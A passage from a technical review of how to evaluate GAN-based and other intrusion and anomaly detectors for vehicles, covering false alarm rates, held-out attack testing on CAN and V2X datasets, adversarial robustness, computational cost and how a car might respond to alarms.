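Sharing one calibration set also makes the p-values dependent on each other. Bates and colleagues proved that a standard test for combining them, with a nominal error rate of 5%, has an actual error rate of 20.5% when it combines three times as many test points as there are calibration points. This effect is negligible when combining ten windows against a calibration set of 100,000, so correlation in the traffic itself is the bigger concern.

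The safest way to find the real false alarm rate is to run the complete rule on normal trips not used for training or calibration, and count the alarms. *SAIDuCANT* (Olufowobi, Young and colleagues, 2019) similarly counts the false alarms a CAN detector based on message timing raises before each attack begins. The detector raised at most one in each of four recordings, while other timing-based detectors averaged more than a hundred.

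Measuring a low false alarm rate takes many hours of driving. If a detector raises no false alarms in ten minutes, its true rate could still be as high as 18 an hour, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 100 hours takes about 300 hours of driving with no false alarms.

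## Testing against unseen attacks and against an attacker who knows the detector

Normal data is enough to set a detector's false alarm rate, but measuring its detection rate requires attacks. To estimate how the detector will do on new attacks, engineers have to keep some of their recorded attacks out of its development and test it on those.

### A test procedure

1. Sort the recorded attacks into families by what they change: extra messages, missing messages, or false values in otherwise normal traffic. Set one whole family aside.
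2. Train the detector and choose its architecture, window length and checkpoint without that family.
3. Set the threshold on fresh normal data for a chosen false positive rate, such as 0.01%.
4. Test once, on trips from days that contributed nothing to training. Measure the detection rate for each type of attack, and the false positive rate again.
5. Run a trivial detector, such as a message counter, on the same data at the same false positive rate.
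6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 at least five times from different random starting weights, and report the worst run along with the average.
7. Put the family back, set the next one aside and start again.
8. Repeat everything on a second car model, with normal data from that car.

The worst of the five training runs matters because a carmaker installs only one trained network and can't recognise a bad run without attack data. The results should also give the number of separate attacks, because a detector that flags 50% of attack windows could flag half the windows in every attack, or flag every window in half the attacks and miss the other attacks entirely.

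None of the GAN detectors for CAN or V2X messages described so far meets all these conditions. Kim, Im and colleagues come closest, since they withheld each of the four Sonata attacks in turn and repeated every experiment ten times. But all four attacks add messages to the bus, so a detector trained on three of them has already seen the main symptom of the fourth. The same objection applies to the flooding attacks that Zhao and colleagues withheld. Seo and colleagues report one set of figures for GIDS, without showing how results vary across training runs or fixing a false positive rate in advance. VehiGAN's designers did fix a false positive rate, but they chose its critics using known attacks.

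### Why message frequency gives most recorded attacks away

The Sonata's bus normally carries about 1,954 messages a second. The table shows the expected effect of each attack on a window of 64 messages, assuming all genuine and injected messages get through.

| Traffic | Messages injected per second | Time that 64 messages take | Injected messages among the 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 33 ms | 0 |
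| Forged engine speed or gear | 1,000 | 22 ms | 22 |
| Random messages | 2,000 | 16 ms | 32 |
| Flood | 3,333 | 12 ms | 40 |

The figure in the flood row is probably a little high, because a bus that busy delays some messages. It roughly matches the flood recording, which has 587,521 injected messages and 17,128 attack windows, or about 34 messages per window.

Measuring the time between messages could detect all four attacks, provided that normal traffic keeps a steady pace. Counting identifiers would also catch the forged engine-speed messages. If the genuine message arrives every 10 milliseconds, its identifier normally takes up three or four of the 64 places, but more than twenty under attack. GIDS reads only identifiers, so these counts are the most obvious evidence available to it. Seo and colleagues did not compare GIDS with a simple count, so its detection rates don't show that the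 GAN was necessary.

Simple timing methods can detect such attacks. Blevins and colleagues compared four of them on injection attacks in the ROAD recordings. The best one grouped messages into bins and beat the methods that fit a probability distribution to the gaps between messages.

Specialists have known about this weakness in the data for years. *Addressing the Lack of Comparability & Testing in CAN Intrusion Detection Research* (2020), the paper that introduced ROAD, reviews the public CAN datasets and finds that their attacks are usually "too easily detectable to truly test the method". Most datasets contained simple injections or simulated attacks, and generally nobody had verified that the attacks affected the vehicle. In June 2026, *CAN We Trust Your Results?* still described the Sonata recordings as mainly message injection. Sharmin, Mansor and colleagues (2024) add in *Benchmarking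 Frameworks and Comparative Studies of Controller Area Network (CAN) Intrusion Detection* that teams use different data, features and metrics, so readers can't tell from the published rates which detector is better.

Heavy injection may also be the wrong threat to test for newer cars. Lampe and Meng (2023) report in *can-train-and-test* that a 2016 Chevrolet Silverado ejected them from the bus if they sent too many forged messages too quickly, while a 2011 Chevrolet Impala rarely did. An attacker on the newer vehicle therefore has a reason to send fewer messages, which also makes the attack harder to detect by counting messages.

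### What masquerade attacks show

ROAD contains 13 recordings of masquerade attacks. The researchers injected forged messages into a real car, then deleted the genuine messages with the same identifier from the recording. The forged messages and the car's other messages were therefore all recorded from a real car, but the car might have reacted differently to the forged messages alone.

Moriano, Hespeler and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Online IDS for Masquerade Attacks in CAN*, tested four detectors on these recordings, none of which uses a neural network or trains on attacks. All four rely on many of a car's signals moving together. For example, the speedometer reading and the four wheel speeds all rise when the car accelerates. The detectors calculate the correlation between every pair of signals in a time window and look for an unusual pattern. Three compare the window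 with an hour of normal driving, and the fourth looks for odd signals within groups that normally move together.

*PhantoMasq*, the graph-based classifier from *Phantom of the Masquerade*, did much better on the same attacks. The table gives AUROCs averaged over many window settings. The middle column shows the best of the four correlation detectors for each attack, though nobody could know in advance which one that would be.

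| Forged signal | Best correlation detector | PhantoMasq |
|---|---|---|
| Four wheel speeds | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| Speedometer at maximum | 0.64 | 0.988 |
| Reverse light off | 0.68 | 0.913 |
| Reverse light on | 0.59 | 0.888 |
| Coolant temperature at maximum | 0.66 | 0.831 |

When Moriano and colleagues picked the best window setting for each attack afterwards, the four detectors still averaged only 0.61 to 0.73.

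PhantoMasq trains on attacks, so the comparison doesn't show that graphs solve the problem. The researchers split every attack recording by time, trained on the first 70% of the attack and tested on the rest, so the classifier is tested on the continuation of an attack it was trained on. They fixed all training settings in advance and ran each experiment five times, which is better practice than in most of this literature. But they acknowledge that the results don't establish how PhantoMasq would do on other recordings, attack types or vehicles.

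The coolant attack is a reason to take that warning seriously. The car sends the coolant temperature only ten times a second, so 78% of the shortest windows during the attack contain no forged message. A detector that used only the forged messages could do no better than chance on those windows, and its AUROC could not exceed about 0.61 (0.22 × 1 + 0.78 × 0.5). PhantoMasq scored at least 0.727 on this attack at every window length, so it must have used other evidence. This could be the car's reaction to the attack, or something else distinctive about those few seconds of driving, which appear in both the training and the test data. If it was something else about those seconds, the classifier would be useless against the same attack on another day.

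Even the score of 0.831 makes detection look better than it was. About 5% of the test windows came from the attack, and average precision was 0.218 for PhantoMasq, compared with 0.995 for the forged wheel speeds.

The correlation detectors illustrate a different problem, the shortage of attacks to test on. The strongest of the four overall scored a perfect 1.00 on the coolant attack when its four-second windows started every 4.0 seconds, but 0.00 when they started every 3.8 seconds. The 26-second recording contains only six such windows, and one or two of them overlap the attack, so both scores depend on where a single window fell.

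Most of the forged signals in ROAD also have extreme values, such as a speedometer reading stuck at its maximum. A more careful attacker would choose a plausible value, and PhantoMasq says its results probably overstate performance against such an attacker.

There is very little evidence on how GANs do here. The average accuracy in *GVIDS* combines masquerade attacks with easier ones.

### Unfamiliar vehicles and unfamiliar attacks

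Lampe and Meng built their dataset to test whether detectors generalise. It has nine attacks on four vehicles: a Chevrolet Impala, Silverado and Traverse, and a Subaru Forester. They carried out many of the attacks while driving on real roads. Each training set comes with four test sets, one for each combination of familiar or unfamiliar vehicle and familiar or unfamiliar attacks.

They tried 18 ordinary machine learning models. The table shows the percentage of attack messages that four of these models detected in the first part of the dataset. All four are classifiers that learn from labelled attacks.

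| Model | Familiar vehicle, familiar attacks | New vehicle, familiar attacks | Familiar vehicle, new attacks | New vehicle, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 31.4 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| Linear support vector machine | 32.8 | 3.6 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Decision tree | 11.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Extra trees | 30.5 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.0 |

The models were mediocre on familiar data and barely worked on any other data. Theory predicts this for classifiers, and it matches the results for the known-attack discriminator in GIDS.

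Other models in the same study have F1 scores above 99% on unfamiliar vehicles and attacks, but these scores could easily be misleading. The best model on the hardest test was BIRCH, a clustering method, with an F1 score of 99.84%. Its recall and accuracy are both 99.90%, which suggests that the software averaged the recalls for normal and attack messages, weighting each by its number of messages.

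BIRCH has the highest F1 score in two of the four tests, but it almost certainly detected no attacks. Suppose a share p of the messages is normal and a model labels every message as normal. Its recall is 1 on normal messages and 0 on attacks, so its weighted average recall is p. Its precision is p on normal messages and counts as 0 on attacks, so its weighted average precision is p². BIRCH's recall of 0.9990 and precision of 0.9979 in one test fit this pattern to within rounding, as do its figures in the other three.

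Moriano and colleagues point out that the forged messages in Lampe and Meng's dataset, like those in the Sonata recordings, compete with the genuine ones, which changes how often their identifier appears. A detector that counts messages might therefore outperform all 18 models. The dataset is most useful for testing whether a detector transfers between vehicles.

Moving a trained detector like GIDS from a Hyundai to a Chevrolet would almost certainly fail, because manufacturers assign identifiers differently and many of the Chevrolet's would be missing from the discriminator's training data. Training a new network on the Chevrolet's normal data is more reasonable. Seo and colleagues propose this and claim that it extends the method to other vehicles, but they tested only the Sonata. The best window length and the threshold of 0.1 might both change, and an engineer would have to find new values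 without using attacks on the new car.

No independent team appears to have re-run GIDS or any other GAN detector on ROAD or can-train-and-test. Moriano and colleagues left out neural networks because they need a lot of computation and large, representative training sets. Lampe and Meng included two neural networks, but neither was a GAN. Kim, Im and colleagues came closest to a re-run by testing an adversarial autoencoder, again on the Sonata data.

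Detectors that don't use GANs also need independent tests. Moriano and colleagues describe an earlier study that tested three vendors' detectors in real vehicles, moving and parked. None was effective against the full variety of attacks.

### Tests against an informed attacker

Withholding some attacks from training tests a detector against someone who doesn't know it exists. An informed attacker might have a copy of the detector and choose data that exploits its weaknesses. Such an attacker could try to make normal messages look abnormal or make an attack look normal, and Shahriar and colleagues tested VehiGAN against both.

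They set the thresholds so that less than 1% of unaltered normal windows raised an alarm. They then made small changes to normal inputs.

| Change to normal inputs | Detector | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 1% | Single critics | No increase |
| Targeted, 1% | Single critics | About 50% on average |
| Targeted, 2% | Single critics | Nearly 100% |
| Targeted at the best critic, 1% | Ensembles with at least five candidates, two or more in use | Mostly below 5% |
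| Targeted at all the critics | Ensembles with more than five candidates, five or more in use | Mostly below 5% |

The single critics are fragile. In a typical critic, changing each of the 120 values in a window by 0.01 pushed about half of the normal windows past a threshold that only 1% had exceeded before. In theory, a Wasserstein critic's slope limit caps how far a small change can move the score. This change moves the window a distance of at most 0.11, so the score of a critic that obeys the limit can't change by more than 0.11. Either the normal scores lie very close together or the trained critics are steeper than the theory allows. Shahriar and colleagues don't report which, though it would be simple to measure.

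Ensembles worked because the critics have different weaknesses. Changes that the researchers tailored to the best critic affected nine others about as much as random noise did. Even an attacker who knew every critic found few changes that fooled all of them. Shahriar and colleagues report an improvement of about 92% in the false positive rate.

A rate of 5% is still at least five times the intended one, and with fifty vehicles nearby it would mean about 90,000 flagged windows an hour. It is less clear how an attacker would use this weakness. Messages are signed, so nobody can alter an honest driver's message in transit without invalidating it. The attacker would have to tamper with that car's sensors, or send the altered messages from their own car, which would then be the one reported. The more practical danger is that a harmless change in the data, such as a new receiver with a small systematic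 error, happens to shift the data in a direction that raises the false alarm rate.

Altering attack messages to hide them failed against all ten single critics. Shahriar and colleagues suggested that the changes moved the messages further from normal data. They concluded that the critics are inherently robust to this kind of evasion and didn't repeat the test on ensembles.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The test used one simple method that makes a single small change, and its failure doesn't show that a longer search would fail too. The 2% limit is also arbitrary. Small limits make sense for images, where a person might notice a larger change, but no person inspects V2X messages, so an attacker can choose any values that serve the purpose. VehiGAN already fails to detect one such attack in its ordinary tests, with an AUROC of 0.49 against a constant offset to every position,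 which requires no knowledge of the detector.

A stronger test would give the attacker a full copy of the detector and many search steps to find false data that evades it. The only limits would be that the data must obey the laws of motion and still cause the intended harm. For example, a falsely reported stationary car must stay in the victim's lane. The test would again measure the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. Research on images has a similar gap, since the attacker in the tests by Wang, Miller and Kesidis knew the classifier but not the discriminator protecting it.

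*GAttack* (Merola, 2025) reports that one existing CAN bus detector caught only 35.29% of a new attack, compared with at least 85% of known attacks.

Seo and colleagues claim that GIDS is hard to manipulate because a deep network is a black box, unlike older detectors, which an attacker could evade after obtaining a copy. They didn't test the claim, and it confuses two meanings of "black box". A network's weights are hard for a person to interpret, but a program can calculate exactly how the output responds to each input. VehiGAN's critics are also deep networks, and anyone with a copy could trigger false alarms in them almost at will.

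Changes tailored to one critic failed to carry over to another, which suggests that keeping the weights secret offers some protection. That protection is fragile for a carmaker, though, because every car of the same model would probably carry the same network and an attacker can buy one. The encoding in GIDS is a better defence against small changes than secrecy is. Its inputs are all zeros and ones, so an attacker can't alter a value by 1% and has to send different messages to change the score.

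According to its published description, GIDS reads only identifiers, so it will pass messages that have false contents but arrive in the correct order. A masquerade attacker therefore doesn't need to change the score.

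## Choosing between a discriminator and other detectors, and acting on an alarm

GIDS can't detect masquerade attacks, and every other kind of detector misses something too. An engineer therefore has to compare what each one needs, what it misses, how fast it runs and what the vehicle would do with its alarms.

### What the alternatives need and miss

| Detector | What it needs | What it tends to miss |
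|---|---|---|
| Message-timing rule | The normal interval of each CAN identifier | False values sent on schedule |
| Physical-limit rule | Decoded signals and someone who knows the limits | Slow or plausible changes |
| Autoencoder | Normal data | Abnormal inputs that it happens to rebuild well |
| Density model, such as a Gaussian mixture | Normal data reduced to a few good features | Anomalies in raw images |
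| Perception network's own confidence | Nothing beyond the network itself | Fake objects that resemble a familiar class |
| Check of one sensor against another | Two sensors covering the same area | Errors that affect both sensors alike |
| GAN discriminator | Normal data and, in practice, some abnormal data for choosing the checkpoint | Inputs unlike both the normal data and the generator's fakes |

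Timing rules take little compute and work reliably on the attacks they cover. Hanselmann and colleagues, who built the autoencoder CANet, acknowledge that a rule based on message frequency detects floods and suppressed messages fairly easily. They name three attacks that rules handle badly: holding a signal at a plausible constant, letting it drift slowly from its true value, and replaying values recorded in a different traffic situation. Replay is mostly undetectable for any detector that looks at one signal alone, because the values were once genuine. CANet can compare related signals, but it needs the manufacturer's table to decode them.

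Seo and colleagues object that timing rules need many updates when the vehicle changes and may miss attacks that their designers did not anticipate. The first objection also applies to GIDS, which needs retraining for each car model.

Simple rules can also beat neural networks at finding sensor faults. The Southwest Research Institute's *Detection and Mitigation of Erroneous and Malicious Data in Vehicle Sensor Networks* compares a "time-magnitude" threshold with an autoencoder and a clustering method on GPS, wheel-speed and LiDAR data altered to imitate faults. The threshold, which apparently limits how large a deviation can become and how long it can last, did best and detected most of the faults. The project summary gives no detection rates, so the result is only a ranking of three methods on one team's simulated faults.

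Checking one sensor against another makes an attack harder, because the attacker must fool both consistently. If the LiDAR reports a car ten metres ahead and neither the camera nor the radar finds one, something is wrong. But the disagreement may only be due to bad weather, since fog impairs a camera long before it affects a radar.

Many vehicles already combine their sensors in one network, but that doesn't check the data for faults. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, distorted recordings from the nuScenes street dataset and ran five camera-radar networks on them. Strong vertical blur on the front camera raised one network's average depth error from 2.0 to 10.4. The most severe radar error they tested, which at least tripled the radar's own depth errors, raised it only to 2.3. The networks rely mainly on the camera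 and use radar as a supplement, so accurate radar data could not make up for a blurred camera. Zhou and colleagues recommend, but have not yet tested, an explicit consistency check and a separate reliability estimate for each sensor.

### The "Context Matters" comparison

The broadest test of GANs against other detectors comes from outside the vehicle field. In *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors: Context Matters*, Škvára, Franců and colleagues (2020) trained more than 1.3 million models on 40 datasets of numerical records and six of images. They gave each method the same chance to find good settings, usually 100 random configurations per dataset.

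They chose among those configurations in two ways. In the first, the validation data contained half of the available anomalies, and they picked the configuration with the best AUROC. In the second, the validation data was all normal, so they used default settings for the older methods, and for neural networks they kept the version that gave normal data the lowest anomaly scores.

They also distinguished two kinds of abnormal image. For a detector trained on photographs of birds, mostly against the sky, a bird on grass is a *statistical* anomaly because the whole picture looks unusual. An aeroplane in the sky is a *semantic* anomaly because only the meaning of the picture has changed. In a car, mud on the lens is closer to a statistical anomaly, and a pushchair in the road is closer to a semantic one.

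The table compares four methods. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the normal data. Nearest neighbours measures the distance from each input to the closest training items. A variational autoencoder compresses each input to a probability distribution before rebuilding it. The feature-matching GAN trains its generator to reproduce the discriminator's internal activations on real data.

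| Data, and what the researchers used to choose settings | One-class support vector machine | Nearest neighbours | Variational autoencoder | Feature-matching GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical records, known anomalies (average rank of 24 methods) | 2.9 | 8.4 | 6.5 | 11.4 |
| Numerical records, normal data only (average rank of 24 methods) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 14.8 |
| Statistical image anomalies, known anomalies (AUROC) | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
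| Statistical image anomalies, normal data only (AUROC) | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Semantic image anomalies, known anomalies (AUROC) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Semantic image anomalies, normal data only (AUROC) | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

A plain GAN did slightly worse than the feature-matching one on numerical records, with average ranks of 12.0 and 15.4. A third GAN, which trains several generators against one discriminator and uses the discriminator's output as its score, came last or nearly last, with average ranks of 22.3 and 20.6.

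The feature-matching GAN clearly outperformed the other detectors on semantic anomalies when the researchers could tune it on known anomalies, but did no better than chance when they couldn't. Much of the drop probably comes from their rule for choosing a version when no known anomalies are available, which picks the one that gives normal data the lowest anomaly score. This rule selects a discriminator that classifies every input as real and so detects nothing. Kong and Ramanan had the same difficulty choosing an OpenGAN checkpoint without real outliers.

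Its win on semantic anomalies is also weak evidence that it would detect unseen attacks. Škvára and colleagues split the anomalies at random between validation and test data, so the test anomalies were of the same kinds as those used for tuning. An AUROC of 0.73 is also modest. On aeroplane photographs, a detector that only counts blue pixels reached 0.68, the same as the variational autoencoder.

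Most differences in rank were small compared with the noise. Škvára and colleagues estimate that they would need another 51 datasets to show that the support vector machine beats the variational autoencoder on numerical records. The GANs were among the fastest at scoring new data, and averaging several models raised their AUROC by about 0.02 but did not help most other methods.

The comparison includes no method newer than 2020, so it leaves out detectors such as PatchCore, which have since overtaken GANs on images of industrial defects. The 2026 advances in finding unfamiliar objects in LiDAR data also came from methods that don't use a GAN.

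### When a discriminator is a reasonable choice

A discriminator is best suited to CAN identifiers, because normal traffic repeats many times a second, each window is small, and the detector needs no decoding table. It may also suit small images of single objects, such as cropped traffic signs, if it also receives the class that the vehicle's classifier chose. In both cases the engineer should have some recorded attacks or faults for choosing a training checkpoint, and should first measure what a simple rule catches on the same data.

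For V2X messages, an autoencoder or a Gaussian mixture on the same physical features did about as well as VehiGAN or better, with less work. A discriminator is a poor choice if it is trained only on normal images of whole street scenes, or if it must detect false values in fields it doesn't read.

Small datasets are another reason to avoid GANs. Han, Chen and colleagues tried GAN-based detectors in *A Unified Anomaly Detection Methodology for Lane-Following of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), but dropped them because training did not converge. They had 32,115 motion measurements for detecting GPS spoofing and between 210 and 2,070 training photographs of each traffic sign. They instead trained a transformer on normal data alone, with no generator, using the gradient penalty from Wasserstein GANs. In a simulator, it flagged GPS spoofing within about six measurements, or 0.07 seconds. GIDS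 trained successfully on about 18,300 windows, so the number of examples can't be the only reason the GANs failed to converge.

An engineer can also run a discriminator alongside a timing rule and raise an alarm when either does. Their combined false alarms must then stay within the vehicle's limit. If that limit is one an hour, each detector may cause about half of that, so both need stricter thresholds than they would alone. The discriminator is worth including only if it catches more additional attacks than the rule misses because of its stricter threshold.

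### Speed and size

GIDS takes 0.18 seconds to process about 1,954 messages, or one second of traffic, on a computer with a desktop graphics card (an NVIDIA GTX 1080). That is about 6 milliseconds per window. Filling a window takes about 33 milliseconds in normal traffic, so an alarm could come roughly 39 milliseconds after the window's first message. A car at 30 m/s travels 1.2 metres in that time. If Seo and colleagues scored the whole second of traffic as one batch, the time for a single window could be different.

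Kim, Im and colleagues compare detectors by arithmetic operations per window, a count that doesn't depend on the computer. They report 3.25 million for their own discriminator, which matches the sizes of its layers, and 51.32 million for GIDS. The GIDS figure seems too high for the design that Seo and colleagues describe, a discriminator with three fully connected layers. Such layers use each weight once per window, and Kim, Im and colleagues count 0.13 million weights for GIDS. With one multiplication and one addition per weight, GIDS would need about 0.26 million operations, less than a tenth of what their own discriminator needs. The larger figure may include the generator, which doesn't run in the vehicle, or may be for a convolutional version of GIDS.

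Processing 30.5 windows a second at 3.25 million operations each takes about 100 million operations a second. This is a very small load for a driving computer but a substantial one for the small processor in a typical control unit. Kim, Im and colleagues note that their detector has to wait for 64 messages before each decision, so they don't call it fully real-time. Doubling the window to 128 messages would double the wait.

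Each VehiGAN critic takes 40 milliseconds, or less than 0.4 milliseconds in the light version, which is also short compared with the roughly one second needed to fill its data window. At motorway speed, a vehicle that has just come into range travels about 30 metres before a receiver can score it.

None of these teams measured its detector on vehicle hardware. A control unit has less memory and computing power than a desktop computer, and it has other tasks to finish on time. The desktop figures show that the networks are small enough to try on a control unit, but not how long they would take to run there.

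### Why a score doesn't reveal the cause

The discriminator reduces a whole window or image to one number, and different causes can produce the same number. Seo and colleagues concede that it is still hard to tell whether a malfunctioning component or an attacker has disturbed the network traffic. An unfamiliar road or a first snowfall could also produce the same score.

Other evidence can narrow down the cause. The table gives the usual pattern for each, and there are exceptions to every entry.

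| Evidence | Fault | Attack | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other sensors on the car | Disagree with the faulty one | Disagree with the targeted one | Several look unusual together |
| The same car elsewhere | Problem continues | Stops if the attacker was at the roadside | Stops when the conditions change |
| Other cars at the same place | Normal | Affected only if the attacker targets them too | Also raise alarms |
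| CAN traffic | Fault codes, or one message stops or changes | Extra messages, or a message from the wrong control unit | Normal format and timing |

No single check is enough to identify the cause of an alarm. A laser at the roadside and a stretch of unfamiliar road can both cause alarms in every car that passes. Comparing sensors helps to tell an attack from unfamiliar conditions, because the laser affects only the LiDAR, while heavy snow also changes the camera image. Comparing CAN bus messages with the sensors helps too. If the wheel-speed message gives 30 km/h while satellite positioning gives 90, the speed message is wrong, but the mismatch doesn't show whether the sensor is broken or somebody is forging its messages.

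To tell an attack from a fault, the vehicle needs evidence about which unit sent the data. Voltage and clock skew can provide it, unless the attacker imitates them. A workshop can also test the sensor, and an attack becomes much more likely if the sensor works perfectly and the false readings came from another unit. Until there is such evidence, the alarm should report abnormal data rather than an attack, because faults and unfamiliar conditions are presumably far more common.

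A detector is useful even when it can't identify the cause. Hanselmann and colleagues suggest that the same analysis of CAN signals could give early warning of technical failures.

### What the vehicle can do after an alarm

Han, Chen and colleagues let the control software respond by stopping the car, warning the driver or asking the driver to take over. Milder responses are also possible.

| Response | Benefit if the alarm is correct | Harm if it is false |
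|---|---|---|
| Save the data and drive on | Evidence for a later investigation | Storage and an analyst's time |
| Ignore one sensor or sender | Removes the false data | Loses true data, perhaps about a real obstacle |
| Slow down | More time to react | Delay, and a risk of being hit from behind |
| Hand over to the driver | A person can judge the scene | An unprepared driver takes over a car that was working |
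| Stop | Ends most dangers from the car's own motion | A stationary car in traffic |

The number of false alarms limits how a car can respond to them. With GIDS-sized windows, a false positive rate of 0.01% gives 11 false alarms an hour. A car could save ten seconds of data after each one and store less than two minutes per hour, but stopping that often would be impractical. Even a false positive rate of 0.0001% gives one false alarm every nine hours. At that rate, a million cars that each drove for an hour a day and stopped at every alarm would make about 110,000 needless stops a day.

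Hanselmann and colleagues write that a detector in a car needs a true negative rate of 100%, meaning no false alarms, because a false alarm might lead to advice to stop or see a mechanic. No detector can guarantee that, so a practical design would save data after any alarm and slow the car only when several windows and a second kind of evidence agree. It would stop the car only if the remaining sensors couldn't support safe driving.

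Ignoring one data source is easiest with V2X, because the receiver can discard the suspicious sender's messages and rely on its own sensors. If the alarm is false, though, the receiver loses a true warning. Ignoring a source is much harder on the CAN bus, because a GIDS alarm covers 64 messages and doesn't identify the false one. The car can't ignore the whole bus, since its brakes and steering may depend on it.

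With cameras and radar, how much detection accuracy a car loses depends on which sensor it ignores. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, removing 70% of the radar points lowered one object detector's average precision by about 3%, while the strongest blur of the front camera lowered it by about 25%. The loss levelled off at nearly the same value for most kinds of blur, probably because the detector by then found very little in the front view and its remaining score came from the other cameras. A car that ignores its front camera would therefore need a perception network trained to work without it. Zhou and colleagues call for this kind of "graceful failover".

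An attacker can also exploit the car's response to alarms, since small targeted changes to the input can cause false alarms, as they did in VehiGAN's critics. If a car stops at every alarm, an attacker who can trigger alarms can stop it without deceiving its driving software. Requiring evidence from a second sensor before any strong response protects against both this attack and ordinary false alarms.

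Regulators require some form of detection but leave the method to the manufacturer. UN Regulation No. 155, whose current version appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union in January 2025, governs the approval of vehicles for cybersecurity. Approval authorities check that the manufacturer has taken measures to "detect and respond to possible cyber security attacks", in the wording reproduced by the Secure Controls Framework, and to log data for investigating them. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* (2026), a guidance page from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, the regulation covers vehicles including cars, goods vehicles and trailers with at least one electronic control unit, and its requirements map closely to ISO 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as perception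 software misreading an unfamiliar scene, and calls for manufacturers to keep monitoring for them after release. Neither the regulation nor ISO 21448 sets a detection rate or a false alarm rate, so a manufacturer that uses a discriminator has to justify the rates it chooses.
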